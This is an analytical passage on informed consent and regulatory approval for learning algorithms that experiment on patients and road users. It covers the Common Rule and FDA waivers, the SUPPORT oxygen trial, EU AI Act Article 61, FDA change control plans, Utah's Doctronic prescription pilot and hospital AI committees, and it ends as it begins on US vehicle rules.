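Even a tightly limited experiment exposes some people to risk partly for the benefit of others, and research rules normally require investigators to ask for their consent first. Under the Common Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019), investigators must explain the purpose of the research, how long it will last and which procedures are experimental. They must also describe the foreseeable risks, the likely benefits and any other treatments that might suit the person better. People must have time to think it over, and they can refuse or leave at any point without losing anything they are otherwise entitled to. A parent or another legal representative can decide for someone who is unable to.

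### Agreeing to odds that change

These consent rules suit a plain A/B test because the odds of receiving each treatment, as stated on the consent form, stay the same throughout. A learning algorithm changes those odds during the trial. In the Michigan ECMO trial, a form with even odds on it would have been wrong by the time the second baby was enrolled.

The operator could update the form before each patient, but the current odds reveal the results so far. A patient who hears that nine in ten people now get treatment B will guess that B is doing better and may ask for it. The operator would then have to explain that the system still gives some people A to gather evidence. The Common Rule supports telling patients this, because it requires investigators, where appropriate, to promise to share significant new findings that could affect someone's willingness to continue.

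A consent form stays accurate for longer if it gives the limits on a patient's chance of receiving each treatment. It might put the chance of getting the newer drug at between 20% and 80%, depending on how earlier patients have done. It should also state which result the algorithm is designed to improve and what care patients will get if they withdraw. If the operator later widens the limits or adds a treatment, patients still taking part should have to agree again.

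Withdrawal is less complete than in an ordinary trial. Staff can return a patient to standard care, but the learning system has already adjusted its treatment rule to that patient's results. Deleting the record does not undo the adjustment, so an engineer would have to retrain the system without that patient's data. People should know before they join whether the operator will retrain the system if they withdraw.

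Drivers may pass through a road experiment in less time than it takes to read a consent form. Suppose a learning algorithm varies the green time at a junction by a few seconds, and 20,000 drivers pass through each day. If each driver spent one minute on a consent form, the reading would take about 333 hours a day in total, and drivers who refused would still have to obey the same lights.

### Waivers for minimal-risk research

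An ethics board can sometimes let researchers go ahead without asking. The Common Rule and FDA's rules now share five conditions for this, which eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects* sets out for FDA-regulated trials. The board must find and document that:

1. the research involves no more than minimal risk;
2. the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
3. if it uses identifiable information or samples, they could not practicably do the research without the identifying details;
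4. the waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare;
5. participants will get further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

FDA was slow to adopt this waiver. Its regulations had allowed exceptions only in certain life-threatening situations, for some military operations and for emergency research. Congress authorised a minimal-risk exception in 2016, and the agency announced the following year that it would not object if boards used one. FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) formalised the change from 22 January 2024. A hospital can now seek a waiver to compare two low-risk versions of an alert, even if the software is a regulated medical device.

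The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia tells its researchers that the practicability condition concerns whether they could do the research, not whether they could get consent. If they will be telephoning some participants anyway, the hospital expects them to ask for consent to the whole study. A clinic whose learner chooses reminder calls would have to explain why its staff could not ask for consent during a call.

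Boards also have to decide whose daily life sets the standard for minimal risk. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's policy, *Waiver or alteration of informed consent and HIPAA authorization*, uses the average person in the general population. *Waived Consent in Perinatal/Neonatal Research* calls the federal definition problematic for premature infants, who all face more risk than a baby born at term. But a board that used the ordinary risks of an intensive-care patient as its standard could classify almost any experiment in intensive care as minimal risk.

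With a learner, the board should apply the waiver conditions to the most dangerous action that the settings permit, because the waiver will cover any patient who receives that action. The waiver for the kidney-alert trial covered a single fixed message, and even that was hard to judge. Emory University's *Waiver of Consent* suggests asking whether the people affected would generally object if they knew about the waiver. An operator could find out by describing the experiment to a sample of former patients.

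The Common Rule contains another consent waiver, which does not require the research to be minimal-risk. It covers research on public benefit or service programmes that state or local officials run or approve, if the researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver. A city's claim that its traffic signals are such a programme would be open to doubt, because the rule's details concern how people obtain benefits or services and how much the programme pays for them. FDA's regulations have no equivalent, so a public hospital could not use this waiver to test an experimental insulin system without patients' consent.

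### Emergency research

A patient who arrives unconscious cannot consent, and treatment may have to start before anyone reaches a relative. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II* (1996) created a "narrow exception" to the consent requirement for research on such patients. Unlike the minimal-risk waiver, this exception can cover dangerous treatments.

eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* lists the current conditions for enrolling patients without their consent. Patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and researchers must have no reasonable way of identifying likely participants in advance. Taking part must offer patients a prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal and other preclinical studies. A doctor from outside the study must agree with the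 review board's findings.

Several protections partly make up for the missing consent. Before the trial, the researchers or the board must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come. The researchers must also tell those communities publicly about the plan, its risks and expected benefits, and publish the results afterwards. An independent committee monitors the trial. For each patient, researchers must try to reach a legal representative while there is still time to treat. If they can't reach one, they must try to ask a family member whether they object. Researchers must tell the patient or family about the study as early as possible, and the patient or family can end participation at any time.

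If a board refuses to approve the study, the sponsor must report the reasons to FDA and to any other board considering a similar study by that sponsor. This makes it harder for a sponsor to keep applying to boards until one approves.

A learner that ranks everyone who comes to an emergency department would probably fail these conditions, because many of the patients can talk and are not close to death. A learner that chooses drugs for cardiac arrest is more likely to meet them, but only if earlier evidence supports each permitted drug and dose. It could still fail them late in the trial, when exploration means giving a dying patient the treatment that now looks worse. The board could require the learner to drop a treatment once the evidence against it reaches a preset level.

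Public support for emergency research without consent is mixed. According to the review *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, about half of the people surveyed in the United States disagreed with it in general, yet a higher proportion would have taken part themselves. Patients were more willing to accept an experimental treatment without consent outside a study than in a randomised trial, even though scientific and ethical review protects them in a trial.

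### Article 61 on a road

The EU's AI Act has its own consent rule for testing high-risk AI systems outside the laboratory. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, a law firm's copy of the text, shows that "subjects of testing" must freely agree before they take part. The developer has to give them clear and concise information about:

- the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause them;
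- the conditions of the test and how long they will take part;
- their right to refuse, or to withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it;
- how to ask for the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions to be reversed or disregarded;
- the test's EU-wide identification number and a contact for further information.

The developer must date and document each person's consent to the test and give them a copy. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that this consent is separate from consent to the use of personal data. It exempts law enforcement from seeking consent to the test when doing so would prevent the test.

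Requirements for consent, notice and the right to refuse work reasonably well in a hospital. A patient can read about a triage system, decline to take part and ask a nurse to disregard its ranking. But another patient in the same queue may wait longer because of that ranking, and it is less clear whether anyone has to ask for that person's consent.

The difficulty of getting consent is clearer with an automated taxi, although separate vehicle-approval law governs most of a car maker's obligations. The passenger can read the information while booking, agree, and later withdraw by getting out at the next safe place. A pedestrian on the crossing ahead can't do any of this, because the developer doesn't know who will be there and nobody can undo the car's decision to brake too late.

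Whether the pedestrian has a right to consent depends on the meaning of "subject". The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the testing, but leaves "participates" undefined. The recital supports a broad reading that includes pedestrians, because it justifies the safeguards by "the possible consequences of such testing on individuals", and a pedestrian may suffer the worst of them. But Article 61 refers to the duration of a subject's participation and to a right to withdraw, which suggests that a subject is someone who has joined the test. A broad reading would also rule out nearly all testing among the public, since no developer can get dated consent from every passer-by. If lawmakers had intended that, they would probably have made exceptions for more than law enforcement.

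The narrow reading is therefore more likely, but it has an awkward result for software that controls traffic signals. Such software has no passengers, so either everyone at the junction is a subject or nobody is. On the narrow reading nobody is, so a developer could satisfy the consent rule without asking anyone, and road users would have to rely on the Act's other testing conditions.

### The SUPPORT trial

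Researchers can also ask for consent but leave out what people most need to know. The best-known dispute over this is about SUPPORT, a trial of oxygen levels in extremely premature infants. Too much oxygen can damage an infant's eyes and cause blindness, while too little can damage the brain or kill. Doctors had known about this trade-off for decades. When hospitals restricted oxygen in the 1950s, far fewer children went blind, but a 1973 analysis estimated that the restriction may have caused some 16 deaths for each child whose sight it saved.

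Between 2004 and 2009, about 22 hospitals enrolled 1,316 infants. Their usual practice was to keep the oxygen saturation of an infant's blood somewhere between 85% and 95%. The researchers randomly assigned each infant to the lower part of that range, 85–89%, or the upper part, 91–95%. HHS gives these results:

| Outcome | Lower oxygen | Higher oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Died before leaving hospital | 130 of 654 (19.9%) | 107 of 662 (16.2%) |
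| Severe eye disease among survivors | 41 of 475 (8.6%) | 91 of 509 (17.9%) |

The difference in deaths was barely statistically significant (P = 0.04), but pooled data from SUPPORT and similar trials in Britain, Australia and New Zealand also showed fewer deaths with higher oxygen. The British and Australian trials stopped early as a result.

Parents received a consent form based on a template that described all the treatments as standard care, with "no predictable increase in risk for your baby". At the University of Alabama at Birmingham, which led this part of the study, the form's risk section listed skin damage from the sensor as the only risk of the oxygen comparison. The form mentioned that lower oxygen might reduce eye disease, but as a possible benefit.

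In March 2013, HHS's Office for Human Research Protections found that the study's form broke the consent rules because it did not describe the foreseeable risks of blindness, brain damage and death. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called on the health secretary to apologize personally to the parents.

Many researchers and bioethicists defended the trial, as did the editor of the journal that published it and the heads of government funding agencies. *Usual Care and Informed Consent in Clinical Trials of Oxygen Management* summarises their argument that nobody could have foreseen additional risks, because every infant got a level of oxygen within the range of usual care. *Comparative effectiveness research* adds that when the trial began, the evidence showed no difference in survival within that range. Some defenders thought the researchers didn't need to ask for consent at all.

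The regulator conceded part of this in a second letter (Office for Human Research Protections, 2013). It had never questioned the ethics of the design, and it agreed that no clear recent evidence had linked oxygen levels within the range to survival. But it maintained that joining the trial changed what happened to infants. One hospital normally kept saturation between 88% and 94%. In the trial, an infant there had more than a one in four chance of a level between 85% and 88%, where many doctors feared that more infants would die. The letter also quoted a 2005 New Zealand consent form, which warned parents that too little oxygen might reduce a baby's chance of survival. Similar wording in the Alabama form would probably have avoided the finding about death and brain damage.

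The regulator has the better argument on disclosure. The researchers were counting deaths because they did not know whether the number would differ between the two levels, and they could have told parents this without predicting which group would do worse. The defenders are right that the later results do not prove the researchers concealed a known danger.

The dispute never led to a settled rule. The regulator suspended enforcement in June 2013 and issued draft guidance the next year. HHS closed the case in May 2025 with a letter that still cited only the draft.

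A learning algorithm restricted to accepted doses may still give people doses that their own doctors would have avoided, near the top or bottom of the accepted range. A consent form should therefore compare the experiment with the care the person would otherwise get at that hospital.

The consent form should also explain how the learner weighs one harm against another. In SUPPORT, 171 infants in the lower-oxygen group (26%) either died or survived with recorded severe eye disease, compared with 198 in the higher-oxygen group (30%). Few parents would consider death and severe eye disease equally bad, but a learner that weighted them equally would have favoured lower oxygen, the option with more deaths.

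### Do people object to experiments?

In 2019, Meyer and colleagues reported that people often disapprove of an experiment comparing two policies even though they accept either policy on its own. In one of nine scenarios, a hospital director wants to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections. Some participants read that the director put the reminder on posters, others that he put it on badges, and others that he ran a randomized experiment comparing the two. On average, participants rated the experiment less acceptable than either policy.

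Patrick Heck, one of the researchers, suggested in Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* that people are averse to these tests because they find it reassuring to think a hospital's director already knows what works, and an experiment reveals that the director does not.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) raised a statistical objection in *Experimentation Aversion*. If 30% of people cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts, then 60% will object to a test that hands out one or the other at random, even though none of them dislikes experiments. The researchers therefore compared each experiment with the policy that a person liked less. Each participant had rated only one option, so they estimated ratings for the less-liked policies by pairing answers from different people. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the apparent aversion to experiments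 disappeared, with average ratings of 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less-liked policies.

The other two scenarios were the hospital reminders and a doctor who randomly assigns blood-pressure drugs. Dietvorst and colleagues did not reanalyse these. They accept that the aversion persists in both, but blame the way the scenarios were written. The director withholds a possible life-saving reminder for no stated reason only in the experiment, and the doctor seems to be running a trial without oversight only in that version. These criticisms are fair, but patients might raise the same complaints about a real hospital experiment.

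Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis repeated one of the original studies in 2023 and got the same result, but they found no general aversion to experiments in six modified versions. They concluded that the effect was neither robust nor generalisable. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the modified versions changed too many things at once to show why the effect disappeared, and that some measures still detected it.

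People may object to a medical experiment even when both treatments are acceptable, but operators cannot conclude from this that the public opposes experiments in general. Meyer and colleagues warned that officials who expect objections may avoid tests or "conduct randomized evaluations in secret", as quoted in Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. Such secrecy would also give people a better reason to distrust later experiments.

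### Changes that nobody measures

A hospital that wants to compare posters with badges may need a board's permission, but it can usually put up posters everywhere without asking anyone. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that hospitals introduce such changes into routine care every day, typically without a randomised evaluation. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian government agencies also found it easier to launch an uncertain programme on a large scale than to introduce it gradually so that researchers could test it.

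As the triage example showed, imposing a harmful change on everyone can kill more people than testing it. Requiring consent only for the test therefore gives managers a reason to impose the change untested, even when that is more dangerous.

That is a good reason to make low-risk tests easier, but it doesn't show that people lose nothing when nobody asks for their consent. Outside a trial, a doctor usually chooses treatment for the individual patient, and random assignment takes some of that judgment away, as it did in SUPPORT. The test would also fail to protect later patients if managers would keep the posters whatever the data showed. The unequal treatment could equally be a reason to tell people about untested changes, rather than to stay silent about tests.

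### Substitutes for individual consent

When an operator can't ask each person beforehand, other procedures can do part of the work of consent.

| Substitute | What it protects | Whom it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | The chance to avoid the experiment, complain or report harm | People who miss the notice or have no other route or hospital |
| Opt-out | An individual's power to refuse | People who do not know they are enrolled, and bystanders |
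| Community consultation | Shared interests, while the design can still change | Anyone who disagrees with the representatives |
| Seats on the reviewing body | A say in the decision, with access to the plans | People whose representatives lose the vote |

Opt-out comes closest to consent, if refusing changes what happens. *Cerebral near-infrared spectroscopy monitoring versus treatment as usual for extremely preterm infants*, the protocol of an international trial, lets hospitals seek approval either to enrol babies unless their parents decline or to ask parents after the trial has begun. The researchers argue that parents can hardly give careful consent in the first hours after such a birth. Asking later lets parents withdraw their baby, but it cannot undo treatment the baby has already had.

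Another design assigns patients to treatments first, then seeks consent only from those assigned to the new treatment. In a survey reported in *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials*, 75.4% of participants recommended that an ethics board approve a trial of this type. This design could suit a learning system that pauses for permission before each departure from usual care. Patients who get usual care would still supply data without specifically agreeing to it, and frequent refusals could leave the system with results from an unusual group.

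None of these arrangements gives bystanders a way to refuse. Drivers can turn off experimental routes in a navigation app, but residents of a quiet street have no way to opt out of the traffic those routes bring. Kaye (2019), in *The ethical justification for inclusion of neonates in pragmatic randomized clinical trials*, argues that ethics boards should evaluate risks to people outside a trial whom it may affect. Boards are more likely to consider bystanders' interests if one member is responsible for representing them.

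US rules already provide representation when individuals cannot refuse. If the president waives soldiers' consent to an experimental drug, the review board must include at least three members from outside the institution who do not otherwise work for the federal government. Those members can challenge the military's account of the risk, but a soldier who objects still cannot refuse the drug.

A city that wants a learning algorithm to vary its signal timings could combine several of these substitutes. It could consult older and disabled pedestrians before setting the shortest crossing time, and give one of them a vote on the panel that approves the test. Signs at the junctions could give the test dates and a telephone number for complaints. If the city later widened the range of timings, it would have to consult and give notice again. Pedestrians still couldn't refuse, so the panel should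 permit only crossing times that it would accept outside an experiment.

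## Getting permission in healthcare

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a learner that adjusts treatment needs an ethics board's approval, and often the FDA's, to test it on patients. It then needs the FDA's authorisation to sell the product, and after that a lawful way to keep changing it. A hospital that builds a similar learner for its own wards may face far fewer checks, because the law excludes some decision-support software from device regulation.

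### Testing a device before it goes on sale

FDA's investigational device rules let a company try an unauthorised device on patients. The study needs more review if the device poses a "significant risk", meaning that it could seriously harm a participant. In that case, the company must apply to FDA for an investigational device exemption, and it cannot enrol anyone until both FDA and an ethics board have approved the study. Otherwise, it needs only the ethics board's approval. The company judges the risk first, but the board can disagree, and FDA can overrule either. A system that learns how to dose insulin would almost certainly count as a significant risk, while software that suggests the order of routine blood tests might not.

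Once FDA has approved a study, the company needs the agency's permission for most changes to the plan. It can change the device in response to what the study has found without permission, as long as the change doesn't significantly alter the device's design or basic principles of operation, but it must notify FDA within five working days. As with an ethics board's protocol, a company whose learner retrains each night can probably avoid constant notices by including the learning rule and its limits in the original plan.

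### Software that the law does not treat as a device

Congress decided in 2016 that some decision-support software is not a medical device at all. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the law's four conditions. Software has to meet all of them:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from a sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
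3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not mainly rely on the software.

FDA reads the third condition as covering software that offers options, not software that issues a single directive. It relaxed this position in January 2026, and no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that FDA made the change without seeking public comment, which is unusual for a revision of this size. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) adds that the agency did not define "clinically appropriate".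 FDA replaced the guidance later that month with a version that gives examples but still no definition.

| What the software does | Position under the current guidance |
|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure from clinical guidelines | Not a device, if the doctor can check the basis |
| Recommends one approved antibiotic from symptoms and recent history | A device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if no other choice is appropriate |
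| Predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours | A device that FDA oversees |
| Interprets readings from a continuous glucose monitor | A device that FDA oversees |
| Recommends treatment directly to patients | A device, unless another FDA policy exempts it |

The relaxed policy does little for a learner that explores. Exploration makes sense only when at least two options are reasonable for a doctor to choose, and the policy does not cover a single recommendation in that case. A learner that compares two accepted antibiotics would have to show the doctor both. If it put one first to learn about it, it would also have trouble meeting the fourth condition. The doctor would assume the order reflected what was best for the patient, and could not review the real basis for it unless the software disclosed that it was exploring.

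FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language how they built the algorithm, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. If a model retrains every night, that description could be out of date by morning. FDA also considers software for urgent decisions to fail the condition, because professionals have too little time to check its reasoning and are more likely to follow its output. For this reason, a learning system that ranks patients in an emergency department would probably still count as a device, even if a nurse made the final decision.

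The four conditions concern what the software does, regardless of who wrote it. A hospital can build a tool that meets them, and change it every week, without involving FDA. But a small change can turn the tool into a device. Suppose a hospital's software lists drug options using laboratory results from the patient's record, and an engineer connects it to a continuous glucose monitor to make the advice more timely. The software now analyses a pattern from a sensor, so it fails the first condition, though nobody outside the hospital may know.

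Under a long-standing policy, FDA does not treat licensed practitioners as manufacturers when they make or alter software solely for their own practice and do not promote it to others. A doctor who writes a dosing calculator for a clinic fits that description well. A hospital group that runs a learning algorithm on thousands of patients at several sites fits it much less well, and should ask FDA before relying on the policy.

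### What goes into a change plan

Companies usually bring a device to market in one of three ways. They can show that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, ask the FDA to classify a new type of device, or, for the riskiest devices, seek full premarket approval. After authorisation, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission. This requirement is unmanageable for a product that changes every night rather than once a year.

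In December 2022 Congress created a way around this, the predetermined change control plan. FDA reviews a company's planned changes together with the device, and the company can later make those changes without asking again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) details what a plan for an AI device should contain. The current edition, FDA (2025), dates from August 2025 and keeps the same three parts. In a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials stressed that the plans are optional.

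The description of modifications lists each change the company intends to make and the performance the changed device must reach. It should state whether software or a person will install the changes, how often they will come, and whether every hospital will get the same ones. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, so "improve the model as data arrive" would be too vague.

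The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The test data must be separate from the training data. If a new version misses the standard set in advance and the company cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the company must record the failure and leave the change out.

The protocol should also compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, so that small losses in performance don't add up unnoticed and harm patients. Suppose an alarm detects 90% of emergencies and the company accepts any update that loses less than 2 percentage points. If each update loses 1.5 points and the company compares it only with the previous version, every update passes, and after ten updates the alarm detects 75%. If the company also compares each update with the original, the second one fails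 because the total loss has reached 3 points.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of unintended bias, and then of all the changes together. A company might plan one update that makes an alarm sound less often and another that extends it to frailer patients. Each could be safe by itself, but together they could leave nurses with fewer warnings about the patients who most need them.

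### Limits on automatic updates

The FDA is willing to consider plans that let software install updates without a person's approval, even continuously, but its advice on how to limit these updates is thin. In the 2024 edition, the agency wrote that "it may be helpful" for companies to set boundaries on the range of automatic updates, and it encouraged them to discuss the details with its reviewers beforehand. An appendix lists further questions for companies to consider, such as what triggers retraining, how they will notice worse performance in some groups of patients, and whether they can return devices to a previous version.

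For an insulin learner, useful boundaries would include a maximum difference between its doses and those of the authorised version, and a minimum number of new patients before it may retrain. The plan should also limit how often the learner can submit updates for testing. If the test wrongly accepts a harmful update 5% of the time, and the system proposes such an update every night, about 18 will get through in a year. Reusing the same test data makes this worse, because the developer gradually fits the model to those patients. The FDA asks companies how they will prevent this, but does not limit how many times they can reuse the data.

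### A permitted update and a forbidden one

In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, software recommends ventilator settings, which a clinician then programs into the machine. When FDA authorised the software, the company had too little data on patients with a particular condition, so its plan allows it to retrain the model for those patients. The retraining is meant to make the recommended air volumes vary less within a specified range.

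In the permitted case, the company gathers the new data, retrains the model and checks it against patients' outcomes and adverse events, using the methods and pass marks in the protocol. The new version passes, so the company installs it at the hospitals concerned, updates the instructions and keeps a record. FDA does not need to see the new version before it is installed.

In the forbidden case, the company retrains the model for the same patients but cannot use the reference standard in its protocol, which is the agreed way of establishing the right answer for each patient, so it uses a different one. The company then needs a new submission, even though the plan lists this change and the new model may be just as good. This is because under the plan FDA gives up its review of each update in exchange for a test fixed in advance. If companies could choose another test once they had the data,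 some would find one that their update passed.

Changes that the plan does not cover need a new submission. FDA's examples include using an alarm to predict a patient's collapse when it is authorised only to detect it, and offering patients a skin-lesion tool meant for doctors. Changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that most changes to the plan itself also require a submission, so a company usually cannot avoid one by first rewriting the plan to allow a larger update. A company that departs from its plan risks seizure of the product or a court order.

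None of FDA's six examples involves a device that explores. In all of them, the device learns by being retrained on data from ordinary use or a separate study. FDA expects each change in a plan to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. If the ventilator software began recommending less-favoured settings for some patients to find out what happened, that change might do neither for those patients, though the company could argue that it would improve the device in the long run. A company that wants to explore with an authorised device should treat the exploration as a study and take it to an ethics board.

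### Does any authorised device learn continuously?

There is no clear public example of an authorised device that keeps retraining itself on patients' results while in use. When FDA issued its guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change over time. A device with a change plan doesn't necessarily retrain itself, since the plan may cover only an annual update that staff install by hand.

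A "locked" device can still adapt to its user without learning a new rule. The Omnipod 5 insulin system, for example, re-estimates how much insulin a person needs from their recent insulin use. It calculates the changing doses with a fixed formula, so a reviewer can test the formula before anyone uses it. A system that rewrites its formula from the results of thousands of patients is much harder to assess, and there is no public record of how well FDA's approach works on one.

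### Why so few devices have a plan

Few companies use change plans even for ordinary updates. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, searched FDA's databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found 794, of which 43 (5.4%) had a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports what the researchers could learn about those 43:

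| Element | Share of plans reporting it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Some of the missing elements may be in documents that the public cannot see. The FDA reviews the whole plan, but the published summary can leave out trade secrets. The 28% with gaps are therefore better evidence of poor public reporting than of poor plans. Either way, a hospital can't check an update against limits it has never seen.

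Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and suspect unidentified barriers. They found that manufacturers with differing levels of experience had got plans authorised, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. When the 2024 guidance came out, the law firm Ropes & Gray suggested two other explanations. A plan takes a lot of work at the start and may not speed up later updates, and FDA's practice of advising companies one at a time could produce inconsistent answers and discourage some of them.

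Timing must account for part of it. FDA authorised the first plan in the study in the third quarter of 2023 but did not issue final guidance until December 2024, so for about two-thirds of the period companies had only draft guidance or none. Many companies may also not need a plan. Minor changes never required a new submission, and a company that expects one major update in three years may prefer to submit it when it is ready.

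The 5.4% figure doesn't show which explanation matters most. It would help to know how many of the 751 devices without a plan later went back to FDA for a change that a plan could have covered. If many did, the plans are probably too hard to get. If hardly any did, most companies are selling products that rarely change, and patients lose little from the shortage of plans.

### Utah's prescription pilot

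In some states, a regulator instead relaxes its rules for one company and watches the results. In January 2026 Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy approved a 12-month pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* calls it the country's first programme to authorise autonomous renewals by AI. It covers 30-, 60- or 90-day refills of drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed for chronic conditions. The National Law Review counts 192 eligible drugs, including some for asthma, anxiety and depression. Patients pay $4 for a renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

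The pilot reduces human review in stages. According to Healthesystems, a physician checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. Dinsmore describes a stricter first stage, with advance review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by random checks on about 10%. If the state instead counts 250 patients in total, most of them could be taking common blood-pressure drugs, and the AI could start renewing an antidepressant by itself after a physician had checked only a few antidepressant renewals.

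Even 250 faultless renewals would not prove much about rare errors, because by the rule of three the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as 1.2%. Random checks on 10% of renewals are even weaker at catching individual mistakes. If five renewals in a batch of 1,000 were dangerous, the checks would miss all five about 59% of the time.

On 20 April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and strongly recommended suspending the pilot, partly because it was concerned that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. In its reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the office pointed out that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. This answers the concern well for the first stage of the pilot, but the concern applies mainly to the later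 stages. The office also promised to involve the board more in vetting future pilots.

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). A renewal that looks routine can be unsafe if another doctor has recently changed the patient's treatment, and patients do not always remember or mention such changes.

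The pilot was still in its first stage after five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Doctronic had previously claimed that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026), though that figure may measure something else. If the first-stage rates held for the next 1,000 requests, the AI would renew about 720 prescriptions. Physicians would disagree with about 65 of them, but would review them only after they had gone to the pharmacy.

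A disagreement does not necessarily endanger the patient. Physicians also disagree with each other, and 91% is hard to judge without knowing how often they do. The figure could also make the AI look better than it is, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and approving a recommendation is easier than reaching a decision from scratch. The state has begun an independent review. Some physicians in that review should decide without seeing the AI's answer, and the review should finish before the AI starts sending renewals unchecked.

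The agreement also requires the company to measure patient satisfaction and the time each renewal takes. Both are reasonable measures of service, but a system that approved every request would score well on them.

Doctronic's pilot is closer to a developer testing a system on the public than to a system experimenting in order to learn. The pilot's stages would also suit a system that learns this way, provided it returned to the first stage after each significant update. Otherwise, the physicians' early checks would apply to a version no longer in use. However, a state can relax only its own rules. FDA's January guidance does not exempt software that replaces a professional's judgment, so a similar system might need federal authorisation even though Utah approved this pilot.

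### Hospital AI committees

Even after a regulator approves a tool, a hospital still has to decide whether to use it, and many hospitals now give that decision to an AI committee. Unlike the FDA, a committee can test the tool on the hospital's own patients. Local results matter because an overall result can hide a possible problem at particular sites, as in the kidney-alert trial.

Many US hospitals were not testing predictive models on their own patients' data in 2023. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals in that year's American Hospital Association survey used AI or other predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked it for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins, and those that had developed their own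 models, were more likely to test locally. Poorer hospitals that bought their software were therefore relying more on tests done on patients elsewhere.

The figures are self-reported, and practice may have improved since 2023. They may also overstate patients' protection, because a hospital could answer yes after one check before installation. A single check is reasonable for a locked model, but if the model changes, the committee has to repeat the test on each significant update, so it needs to know when one arrives.

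A hospital may not learn promptly that a supplier has updated a model. Dabek and colleagues found that, among change plans that included a way of notifying users, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, but only 30% used direct correspondence and 18% used release notes. A committee should therefore make direct notice a condition of purchase, along with the right to postpone an update until the hospital has tested it on recent records. It should also ask whether the supplier adapts the model to each site, because if so, good results at another hospital may come from a different version.

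If a hospital builds a tool itself and the device rules don't cover it, the committee may be the only body that ever reviews it. The engineers who wrote the tool will know it best and should explain it to the committee, but they should not vote on whether to use it. The committee also needs to approve in advance which settings the engineers can change on their own. Turning on exploration, connecting a new sensor or letting the tool place orders without a doctor should each require a new decision from the committee, and the last two could also make the tool a device that needs the FDA's permission.

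## Getting permission to test automated vehicles on public roads

A hospital committee can test a tool on its own patients' records before anyone switches it on, but a city has no equivalent check on a robotaxi before it drives on the city's streets. Many of the people the robotaxi puts at risk are outside the car.

A developer usually tests one fixed version of its software and uses the fleet's recordings to help train the next. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, ran test cars in Los Angeles from spring 2025 to map the area and learn how people there drive. *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) reports that the company then began carrying employees and their families and friends in November 2026. This isn't automated experimentation in the strict sense, because the cars don't try different actions to learn from the results.

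### US federal law

No federal agency approves a new car model before it goes on sale in the United States. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them. According to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026), the agency investigates when a certified vehicle appears not to comply. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and mirrors, but not whether software can drive. Waymo fits its sensors and software to Jaguars designed for human drivers, so it can put a new driving system on the road without NHTSA's permission.

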